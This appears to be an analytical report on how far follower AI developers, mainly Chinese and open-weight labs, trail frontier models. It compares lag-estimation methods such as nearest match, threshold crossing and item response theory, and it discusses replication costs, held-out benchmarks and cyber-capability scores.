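# Which frontier AI capabilities are hard for followers to copy cheaply

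## What makes an AI capability cheap or costly to copy?

A frontier AI model is at or near the highest capability available at a given date. The few companies that build such models are the leaders. Followers are developers whose best models reach a capability after a leader has shown it. Most followers that outsiders measure are Chinese or release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Followers often match the leaders' published test scores within months, sometimes on much smaller budgets. But those scores cover only part of what a model can do, and some abilities may cost far more to copy than others.

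At the start of December 2026, the leaders are three American companies, Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Which comes first depends on the test. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). In the Arena ranking, where people vote between anonymous answers, Google came first in late November, Meta fourth and Anthropic seventh, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*AI大模型周榜*, 2026). The best Chinese model there, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was 22nd.

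Besides Moonshot, the Chinese followers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best public closed models on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, 177 days behind.

### How developers make and run a model

Leaders publish little about how they build their models. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, gives a fuller account, documenting a family of six models from start to finish. The largest has about 375 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

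The K2 Team first pre-trained its model, teaching it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Pre-training gives a model most of its knowledge and uses most of the computing power, or compute. For leading models, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Mistakes at that scale are expensive, so the team made the main choices beforehand using small experiments. For instance, it chose its mix of data by predicting how each candidate mix would score at full size. It then ran a shorter stage on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including long documents and records of AI agents at work.

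Post-training then improves the model at particular kinds of work, largely through reinforcement learning. The model acts in a simulated environment, such as a search engine or a sandboxed computer. A verifier scores the outcome, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions this way, in areas such as search and tool use, and merged them into one model within minutes. A final round of training on worked demonstrations addressed the remaining weaknesses. Post-training took 13.3 days of running time. That excludes the time between stages, when the team prepared data, ran test experiments and waited for machines, which also costs the developer money.

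Running the finished model, called inference, takes compute every time someone uses it. The amount has grown since developers began to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A follower with an equally good model therefore still needs enough chips to serve it.

### How a capability spreads

Published methods are the most open route to copying a capability. Research papers describe network designs and training algorithms, and leaders and followers read each other's papers. But developers usually don't publish the full recipe. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included its data recipe. An exception came two months later, when the K2 Team's release included training data and the code that produced it. Downloadable weights let a developer skip much of the recipe. The *Composer 2 Technical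 Report* (2026) describes a coding model made by training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further on code and then with reinforcement learning.

Sometimes knowing that a capability is possible is enough for followers to copy it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory succeeds, others stop wondering whether the idea works and focus on rebuilding it. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers followed within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's version, R1, took about a tenth of o1's training compute, although its figure for o1 is speculative.

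People also carry knowledge between companies, whether or not they change jobs. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) describes Silicon Valley researchers trading technical secrets with friends from rival companies after work, while Chinese laboratories build openly on one another's work. This exchange does not clearly favour followers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers around twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs, so talent also flows towards the frontier.

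The remaining route is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs or judgements of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that distillation cannot advance the frontier by itself, because it needs a stronger model to learn from.

### The reproduction of AlphaFold 2

A case from biology shows how far a follower can get on a rough outline. In late 2020 Google's laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. It had far outperformed every rival at CASP14, a blind test that the field holds every two years. DeepMind had not yet published the method, but it described the main ideas at the conference:

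- The network started from the sequences of related proteins, where earlier systems had used statistics calculated from them.
- It used attention, a mechanism that relates distant parts of a sequence to each other.
- It passed information back and forth between the sequence and a map of distances within the protein.
- It refined the positions of the atoms directly in three dimensions.
- DeepMind trained the whole system in one piece, from sequence to final coordinates.

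The exact architecture, the formulas that training minimised and various training tricks stayed private.

A group led from the University of Washington set out to rebuild DeepMind's method. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) describes how they tried different combinations of the five ideas and many ways of connecting them. They first built a network with two tracks, one for the sequence and one for the distance map. The design that did best added a third track, which worked on the three-dimensional coordinates at the same time. They published the result, RoseTTAFold, on 15 July 2021, the same day DeepMind published its method.

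After about seven months of work, RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2 but did not match it. Epoch AI estimates from published charts that RoseTTAFold scored roughly 80% and AlphaFold 2 roughly 90% on a standard measure of similarity to the true structures. For some purposes the remaining difference hardly mattered. RoseTTAFold's predictions helped researchers solve four protein structures from X-ray data that they could not solve with earlier models.

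The group that built RoseTTAFold was unusually well placed to follow AlphaFold 2, because it had come second at CASP14. A team without its software and experience would surely have needed longer. The evidence on cost is also weaker than the evidence on time. Epoch AI estimates that training RoseTTAFold took about half the compute of AlphaFold 2, but that estimate covers a single training run and excludes discarded designs and researchers' salaries.

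### Paying less and arriving late

Replication cost is what a follower must spend to match a capability, relative to what the leader spent. Lag is how much later the follower arrives. A short lag doesn't prove that copying was cheap, though people often treat it as proof.

How quickly a follower matches a capability can be a misleading guide to what the copy cost. Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on a new capability, of which $900 million goes to experiments to find out what works and $100 million to the final training run. One follower waits until the method is widely understood, spends $20 million on experiments and $80 million on its own run, and finishes eight months after the leader. Another follower hears of the idea early, repeats most of the experiments, spends $950 million in total, and finishes three weeks after the leader. Release dates alone would make the capability look easier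 to copy in the second case, although the second follower spent 95% as much as the leader and the first spent 10%.

AI developers' budgets are mostly secret, but two followers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research and development (R&D) compute spending when they listed shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of that spending paid for the final training runs of released models, and compared the result with an earlier estimate for OpenAI. The last column below shows the remainder, which pays for experiments, generating training data and models that are never released.

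| Developer and period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $109 million |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $189 million |

A follower that could copy would need few experiments and could put most of its compute into the final run, but neither company put most of its compute there. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with more borrowing, but it depends on a very uncertain estimate for one video model, between $5 million and $51 million. Without the company's video models, the share drops to about 12%, which is a lower bound because the total still includes the experiments behind those models. Denain and Wu call the evidence on catching up inconclusive, with only three companies to compare.

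Epoch AI concludes from the same pattern that followers still have to pay for experiments even when they borrow knowledge. That seems right, but the shares alone cannot show how much followers save. In dollars, the two Chinese companies spent between 1/41 and 1/24 as much as OpenAI on everything besides final runs. Copying may explain part of that difference, but the two companies also had much less money and aimed at a target that OpenAI had already passed.

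### What could make a capability resist copying

An ability is harder to copy when a model's outputs reveal little of it. A follower can collect a leader's solutions to mathematics problems and train on them. It is much harder to capture what lets a model stay on task for a day or withstand a determined attacker, because outsiders see only fragments of that behaviour. A leader can also keep its strongest model private or offer it only to chosen customers, which leaves followers with no outputs to collect.

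Some capabilities are costly to copy because they require expensive inputs, even if the follower knows how to build them. According to Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Even a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime. Reinforcement learning adds another cost, because the follower needs environments for its model to practise in.

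Tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and cannot fully write down, also makes capabilities harder to copy. Chipmaking is the best-known example, but AI has smaller-scale ones. When the K2 Team trained its smallest model on mathematics, the model's answers lost their variety and learning broke down. The team got around this by alternating mathematics with coding. For two larger models, it found that a coding specialist performed better if it started from a version already trained on mathematics. The team published these findings, but most developers keep theirs private, so followers have to repeat the same mistakes.

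Finally, having a capability can help a developer improve it further. Users of a popular product provide feedback that its developer can use to improve it. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) mentions that reinforcement learning directly on such feedback might help closed developers pull ahead of open-weight models. AI that speeds up AI research could have a stronger effect, since leaders can run more copies of better models. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged the gains from this speedup perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected them to grow within a few years.

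### Three explanations for any gap

A follower that scores well below a leader may be unable to catch up without spending nearly as much as the leader did. It may already be catching up and need more time. Or it may not have tried, because its customers want something else. For example, its customers may be Chinese developers who prefer a cheaper model to the most capable one.

Comparing models on a single date cannot show whether followers lag because they need time, because the capability is costly to copy, or because nobody has tried to copy it. If followers only need time, each new model should reach the leader's old score after a similar delay, without a jump in spending. If the capability is costly, followers who are plainly working on it should stay behind until their budgets approach the leader's. If nobody has tried, the gap should shrink quickly once somebody makes a modest effort.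 The useful evidence is therefore a series of tests over time, along with some record of what followers spent and what they were aiming for, which is the hardest part to get.

RoseTTAFold's shortfall had possible causes of all three kinds. Limited computer memory kept Baek and colleagues from training on large proteins whole, so they used pieces, and better hardware would have cost money. One version of their system ignored the protein's side chains, and they expected it to improve once they added them. DeepMind had also used several chips for days on a single prediction, while the Washington group preferred a quick method that could run on a public server. That difference seems to have been partly a choice and partly an unsolved problem, because the group also tried a slower approach, which produced some better structures that their software could not reliably pick out from the rest.

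How long a lead lasts depends on why followers are behind. A lead in something cheap to copy ends soon after followers learn what to build and finish a training run. A lead that rests on expensive inputs can last as long as the leader outspends everyone else, so it depends on budgets and access to chips. If followers have not tried to catch up, the lead may look just as secure from outside but could disappear within months of someone deciding to compete.

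## How far behind are the followers, and why do the estimates differ?

Before Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, American policymakers and AI executives took comfort in estimates that put China six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Estimates published during 2026 range from about six weeks to about eight months. Much of that spread comes from the choice of tests and the rule for converting scores into months, though followers' models also differ in quality.

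In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be roughly as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The same month, Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) estimated a shorter average lag for the best open-weight models.

Several other estimates start from scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and combines the results into indices. In June, the programmer yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) used these scores to estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched the same model to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. The newsletter writer scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) got very different estimates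 for Kimi K3 from two indices.

| Date | Follower | Lag | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months | Item response theory, CAISI's tests | CAISI |
| May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | 4 months on average (8 points) | Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Edwards and Emberson |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | Nearest match, Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | yaroslavvb |
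| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months | Item response theory, CAISI's tests | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | about 1.5 months | Neighbouring models, Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | scaling01 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | about 5 months | Neighbouring models, preliminary ECI | scaling01 |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Nearest match, Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Raschka |

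These estimates also differ in whom they count as followers. Edwards and Emberson look at open-weight models from any country, while CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. Epoch AI also compared the two countries and found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Lags vary by subject too. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a longer lag in cybersecurity than most of the overall estimates.

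### Matching a follower to an earlier leader

The simplest method, nearest match, needs only a list of scores and release dates. An analyst takes the follower's score on an index, finds the first closed model that scored at least as high, and counts the time between the two releases. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The first closed model at that level was GPT-5.4, which came out 3.4 months earlier. The leader's current score doesn't affect the result, even though Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

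Estimates of the lag depend on the day it is measured. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, Raschka put the model level with Claude Fable 5.1 and 64 days behind. By 3 December the lag had grown by 29 days, although neither model's score had changed. A follower's lag is therefore shortest when its model is released, and an average over several months will usually be longer. Estimates also depend on which date counts as the release. Artificial Analysis had already scored Kimi K3.1 Pro by 27 October, and counting from then would cut the lag to 56 days.

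### Timing each score level

A second method, the threshold-crossing clock, sets score levels on each benchmark, for example every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model passing a level and the first open-weight model passing it. The analyst assigns that lag to the follower's release date and combines the results across levels and benchmarks. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several levels in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed some of the same ones 130 days later. R1's lag is also 130 days in Raschka's index.

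This method uses more evidence than a single index score, because one strong new open-weight model can provide lags for several levels at once, including some that frontier models passed long before. But it requires testers to have run all the important models. If they skipped the first open-weight model that would have passed a level, the measured lag is too long. The method also leaves out every level that no follower has reached, and those may be the hardest to copy.

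### Putting models and tasks on one scale

Testers rarely run every model on every benchmark, and old benchmarks become so easy that they no longer distinguish between good models. To address this, CAISI and Epoch AI use item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams.

CAISI gives each model a number for ability and each task a number for difficulty. On the scale of its published scores, the chance P that a model solves a task is:

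P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(ability − difficulty) / 400))

A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Every extra 400 points of ability multiply its odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten.

In its May evaluation, CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 1,260, Claude Opus 4.6 at 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. On a task with a difficulty of 1,000, DeepSeek V4 Pro falls 200 points short, so its chance of solving the task is 1 / (1 + 10^(200/400)), or about 24%. Opus 4.6 has about an even chance, and GPT-5.5, with 260 points to spare, has about an 82% chance. GPT-5.5's odds of solving the task are roughly 14 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

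Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties beforehand, so a fitting program searches for the values that best reproduce a table of results. It rates tasks as difficult if only strong models solve them, and rates models as able if they solve many of those tasks. CAISI's fit covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, with five subject areas weighted equally. CAISI then plotted abilities against release dates to see when American models were at DeepSeek's level.

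The ECI uses a related approach, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes in detail. The index uses scores on whole benchmarks and adds a slope for each one, because some benchmarks separate similar models better than others. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its *Methodology* compares two equally difficult benchmarks. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the ECI should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a puzzle test.

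These scores have wide error ranges. In May, Epoch AI put Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at 151.6, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that rate, the range for Kimi K2.6 covers about nine months of progress. The gap between two models' scores is probably more certain than either score, since the same errors tend to shift similar models' scores in the same direction.

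At 14 points a year, the eight-point gap that Edwards and Emberson report corresponds to about seven months, but they give a lag of four. This is likely in part because they treat a closed model as ahead only when its score is significantly better, which shortens the lag whenever error ranges overlap but doesn't change the gap in points.

Item response theory also suits AI results less well than exam results, because there are far fewer models than students. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six AI benchmarks and found that the fitting methods fast enough for large benchmarks could rank models unreliably when there were few models or their abilities were unevenly spread. CAISI's version is one of the simplest, which should make it more stable, but it still uses only 35 models.

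### Looking back and looking ahead

All the lags in the table are backward-looking, meaning they measure the time since the frontier was where the follower is now. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. Suppose a follower is 10 points behind, the leader gained those 10 points over the past six months, and the follower gains 10 points a year. The backward-looking lag is six months, and the forward-looking lag is twelve.

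The forward-looking lag is closer to what a company or government usually wants to know, but it requires a forecast. In July, scaling01 made one for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched in April for a restricted group of users. Anthropic's own scores suggested an ECI of about 161. At their recent pace, Chinese models would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's launch, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months. Moonshot was improving faster than the Chinese frontier as a whole, and on its own trend would reach it on 23 December 2026.

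Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, seems to have arrived somewhat ahead of the forecast. On Raschka's figures, it had overtaken Claude Fable 5 by 4 November, just under five months after Fable 5 came out and about seven months after Mythos Preview, which Scaling01 put one point above Fable 5. This is only a partial check, and the two calculations use different indices. The backward-looking lag on the same day was only 64 days, because Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 and reached the level of the newer Fable 5.1.

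Extending a straight line can also make the lag look too short. In June, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extended the trend in lags on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and projected that the lag would reach zero on the date in its title. On that date, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on the company's Progress Index.

### Kimi K3 on different indices

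Moonshot announced Kimi K3 with results from 35 benchmarks it chose itself. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Fable 5 on 12. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, K3 came third, between Opus 4.8, which was 49 days older, and Fable 5, which was 37 days older. Scaling01 interpolated between those two models and estimated a lag of about 1.5 months.

Epoch AI had not published an ECI score for K3, so scaling01 calculated a preliminary one from the few suitable results that Epoch AI and Moonshot had released. The score was 155.5, between those of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. Those models were 5.3 and 4.4 months older than K3, so this lag is about three times as long as the first.

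The two indices emphasize different skills. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index at the time, and K3 was good at both. The preliminary ECI included FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which K3 still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Unlike an index with fixed weights, the ECI also accounts for each benchmark's difficulty.

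Noise in the preliminary ECI score probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The score's error range was 153.9 to 158.2. Even at the top of that range, K3 would have been roughly level with GPT-5.5, which came out 84 days earlier. That is a lag of nearly three months, well above 1.5.

Artificial Analysis has since launched its Progress Index to compare models over time, and Raschka used it to calculate that K3 was 95 days behind when its weights became public. Moonshot had planned to publish the weights on 27 July, 95 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Even two indices from the same company can therefore give quite different lags, and the wait for the weights accounts for only 11 days of the difference.

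Changing the tests can widen the measured gap. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its Intelligence Index, adding two benchmarks, upgrading three and removing three. Tests with private questions or answers now make up 60% of the index. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Kimi K3.1 Pro was well behind on the new science tasks but had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test that Artificial Analysis had kept.

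Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to expressing the gap as one number because that hides which capabilities followers have matched. K3's short lag may well be the useful estimate for someone choosing a model for everyday work. A broader index seems the better guide to the cost of copying a frontier model, even though K3's early ECI score was based on few tests.

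### The dispute over CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4

Estimates vary most for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. Its nearest match on the Artificial Analysis index was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which yaroslavvb calculated to be 2.2 months older. CAISI estimated that it was eight months behind.

The most obvious objection is that outsiders cannot repeat all of CAISI's tests. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI keeps the test private so that developers cannot train on it, but this also prevents outsiders from checking it for bugs or unfair grading rules. In May, CAISI promised a detailed description of PortBench. Its July assessment of GLM-5.2 still listed the test as non-public.

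PortBench does not account for the whole gap, however. DeepSeek V4 Pro was also far behind on two other benchmarks:

- On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, it scored 46% against 79% for GPT-5.5. A separate organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, developed the puzzles and keeps them from the public.
- On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking challenges, it scored 32% against 71%. CAISI put this test together, but its July report describes it as public.

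On the other six benchmarks, no more than seven percentage points separated the two models.

Another objection is that DeepSeek might have scored higher with a developer's own agent program or a higher token limit. CAISI ran all the models with the same simple agent program, the software that gives a model tools and returns their results. It also limited tokens to one million for each of PortBench and the hacking challenges, counting each token a model reads as a fraction of one it writes. Such settings can change scores considerably. On the revised Artificial Analysis index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest.

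CAISI replies that identical conditions make the comparison fair. It also ran DeepSeek V4 Pro at maximum effort with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published result on a science test to rule out a faulty installation. These steps answer the charge of carelessness, but a fair comparison could also use equal budgets in dollars instead of tokens. DeepSeek charges much less per token than the makers of the leading American models, so its model would then have been able to work for longer. However, the token limits applied only to agent tasks, so they cannot explain the poor result on ARC-AGI-2.

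The remaining objection is that CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in the result. According to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026), DeepSeek had disputed CAISI's choice of benchmarks before but did not immediately respond to this evaluation. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select them by their results. It also published findings that favour DeepSeek. V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, and on five of seven benchmarks it cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability.

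Fixing the benchmarks in advance prevents evaluators from dropping those with unwelcome results, but the initial choice can still affect the estimate. CAISI gave five subjects equal weight, so ARC-AGI-2 alone determined a fifth of the result. CAISI also published a chart comparing DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks with its own. CAISI's half exaggerates the contrast by showing only tests on which V4 Pro fell behind, although the eight-month estimate uses the full set.

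Similarly, GLM-5.2's estimated lag is about six months in CAISI's tests and 3.4 months on the Artificial Analysis index. So CAISI's tests seem to produce longer lags in general, as the ECI did for Kimi K3. Eight months is believable for broad ability under CAISI's conditions, but it is at the high end, and part of it will be hard to trust fully until someone outside the US government can run PortBench.

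### When leaders hold models back

Almost every estimate counts from public release dates, but developers have working models before they release them. Raschka notes that closed laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with private models. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Its restricted launch followed on 7 April, and Fable 5, which scored about the same, reached the public on 9 June. A follower that matched Fable 5 on the day it came out would have had no lag by public dates, but it would have been 63 days behind the restricted launch. It would have been perhaps 105 days behind Anthropic's own staff, though the February version may not have been the finished model.

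Delays like this can make followers appear to catch up when leaders have only stopped releasing models. Scaling01 suspected this had happened with Kimi K3, and guessed in July that Anthropic and OpenAI had already finished training Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. Fable 5.1 came out at the start of September. Followers also have unreleased models, so public dates understate the lag only if leaders hold theirs back longer. Scaling01 thinks they do, and estimates that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add another month.

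The right starting date depends on what the lag is meant to measure. A government that wants to know who has the strongest AI should count from the day a model first works inside the company. That date is too early for measuring the cost of copying, because followers cannot learn from a model they have never heard of. Mythos Preview's restricted launch fell between internal use and general release. From April, rivals knew what the model could do, but most could not use it.

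## Do followers match the whole range of a frontier model's skills or only its best-known scores?

Developers choose which results to advertise, and they can train for tests whose problems are public. Held-out benchmarks keep their problems private, so they are harder to prepare for. If followers mostly match frontier models' scores on well-known public benchmarks, they should do worse on held-out ones. On average they do, but the secrecy of the problems explains only part of the difference.

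### Public and held-out tests

In 2026 the people who run WeirdML, itself a held-out benchmark, compared open-weight and closed models on nine public and eight held-out tests. They measured how long open-weight models took to reach each score level after closed models had reached it, which gave them about 110 usable lags. The best open-weight models trailed by roughly 4 to 6 months on the public tests and 8 to 10 months on the held-out ones. Both lags were shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and have grown since.

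The public group includes GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, and MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam. The held-out group includes FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-2 and the time horizons published by the evaluator METR, which measure the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts. The analysts suspect that open-weight developers leave some public test problems in their training data, tune their models to the tests, or both. The analysts also guess that the gap in real work is larger still, because even held-out benchmarks favour tasks that a program can grade, and developers train on such tasks.

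Several weaknesses in the data probably make the held-out lag look too long:

- Some held-out tests are partly exposed, and the clearest cases help closed models. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath, and ARC-AGI's testers send its puzzles through the developers' own servers.
- To protect their problems, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies. A faulty installation there can lower a score without anyone noticing.
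- The first model to pass a score level has usually had some luck. Testers tend to run more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models get more chances to be lucky.

The lag on public benchmarks is less reliable because several of them, including MMLU, rely largely on scores that developers reported themselves. The public and held-out benchmarks also cover different subjects. Open-weight models lagged most in reasoning, but all three reasoning benchmarks were held-out, so the data cannot separate the effect of the subject from the effect of keeping the tests secret. The near doubling of the lag therefore probably overstates how much followers gain from seeing the tests.

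### GLM-5.2 on one evaluator's tests

CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 avoids some of these problems because a single evaluator ran the model on its own servers. Z.ai had rated the model's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, the held-out test of rewriting programs in another language.

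The table gives scores in per cent. The last two columns divide each American model's odds of success by those of GLM-5.2.

| Benchmark | Access | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Odds ratio, GPT-5.5 | Odds ratio, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | Public | 75.3 | 81.0 | 87.1 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| PortBench | Held-out | 41.7 | 78.0 | 60.7 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
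| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Public | 39.3 | 70.5 | 48.4 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| ExploitBench (attacking a browser engine) | Public | 21.4 | 40.7 | 38.1 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad problems) | Public | 74.5 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Public | 91.4 | 95.5 | 90.9 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 81 to 19, or about 4.3, and GLM-5.2's are 75.3 to 24.7, or about 3.0, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 1.4 times as high. The same calculation for PortBench gives about 5. These ratios are only illustrative, because a PortBench score is the share of hidden checks that a rewritten program passes, not the chance of finishing a task. ExploitBench also gives credit for partial progress.

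Odds are still a better guide than percentage points, because the percentage-point gap between two models shrinks as a test becomes easy. If two models are 200 points apart on CAISI's ability scale, the stronger should score 76% on a test where the weaker scores 50%, and about 98% on a test where the weaker scores 95%. The odds ratio is 3.2 both times. CAISI's assessment also covered three mathematics contests, but every model it lists scored at least 95% on all of them, so these contests barely distinguish leaders from followers.

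PortBench, a single held-out benchmark, is weak evidence that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 towards public benchmarks, because the result depends on which frontier model it is compared with. GLM-5.2 is close to GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-bench Verified but far behind it on PortBench. Against Opus 4.8, the gap is the same on both benchmarks, with Opus's odds of success 2.2 times GLM-5.2's. Opus 4.8 also trails GPT-5.5 by 17 percentage points on PortBench while beating it on SWE-bench Verified, so frontier models have uneven profiles too. The difference between benchmarks partly returns against Anthropic's stronger Mythos Preview, with odds ratios of 2.8 on SWE-bench Verified and 5.6 on PortBench.

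### Wide gaps on tests that anyone can download

GLM-5.2 is also far behind GPT-5.5 on CTF-Archive and ExploitBench, which are both public. This suggests that secrecy isn't the main reason for followers' poor results. Both benchmarks are difficult, as is PortBench. The highest score on any of the three in CAISI's assessment was 80%, so strong models still had room to pull ahead.

Kimi K3 did little better on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and asks it to build the most powerful attack it can. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, K3 scored 32%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to the technology news site The Decoder. On average, they achieved the most serious result, running any code they liked,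 on 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 never achieved it. The institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards for the test, so those models' scores reflect their full ability rather than what ordinary customers can use.

Followers may also have put little effort into these skills. Z.ai reported no cyber results for GLM-5.2 in June, but it advertised the hacking ability of its next model, GLM-5.3, which was available by mid-October. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score as 54.4%, more than twice what CAISI had measured for GLM-5.2. The two tests may have used different settings, but such a fast rise suggests that part of the earlier gap came from a lack of effort.

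GLM-5.3 was still behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, where Mythos 5 scored 78%. On CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6%. Scores this close may mean that CyberGym no longer distinguishes between strong models. In a six-hour test of developing attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247, so a buyer who saw only the CyberGym scores would wrongly conclude that Z.ai had caught up in cybersecurity.

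### Lags in particular subjects

Followers lag by more months in some subjects than in others, but testers disagree about which subject has the longest lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October, compared with four months for overall ability in May. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. Its cyber ability matched that of Opus 4.6, a model about four months older, while its overall ability lagged by about six months. Either the different tests or the different models could explain the disagreement.

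Epoch AI also tested how well models reason about 60 photographs of partly built IKEA furniture, a skill that few developers are likely to have trained for directly. Open-weight models trailed the frontier by about seven months. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a seven-month lag can mean a large difference in ability, about 36 percentage points if progress was even.

Kimi K3's results were especially uneven. It ranked first in an arena where people compare web pages made by different models, with a rating of 1,679 to Claude Fable 5's 1,631. But it solved only about 39% of the problems on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90%, according to Epoch AI data reported by The Decoder. That is an odds ratio of about 14, far larger than any in the table above.

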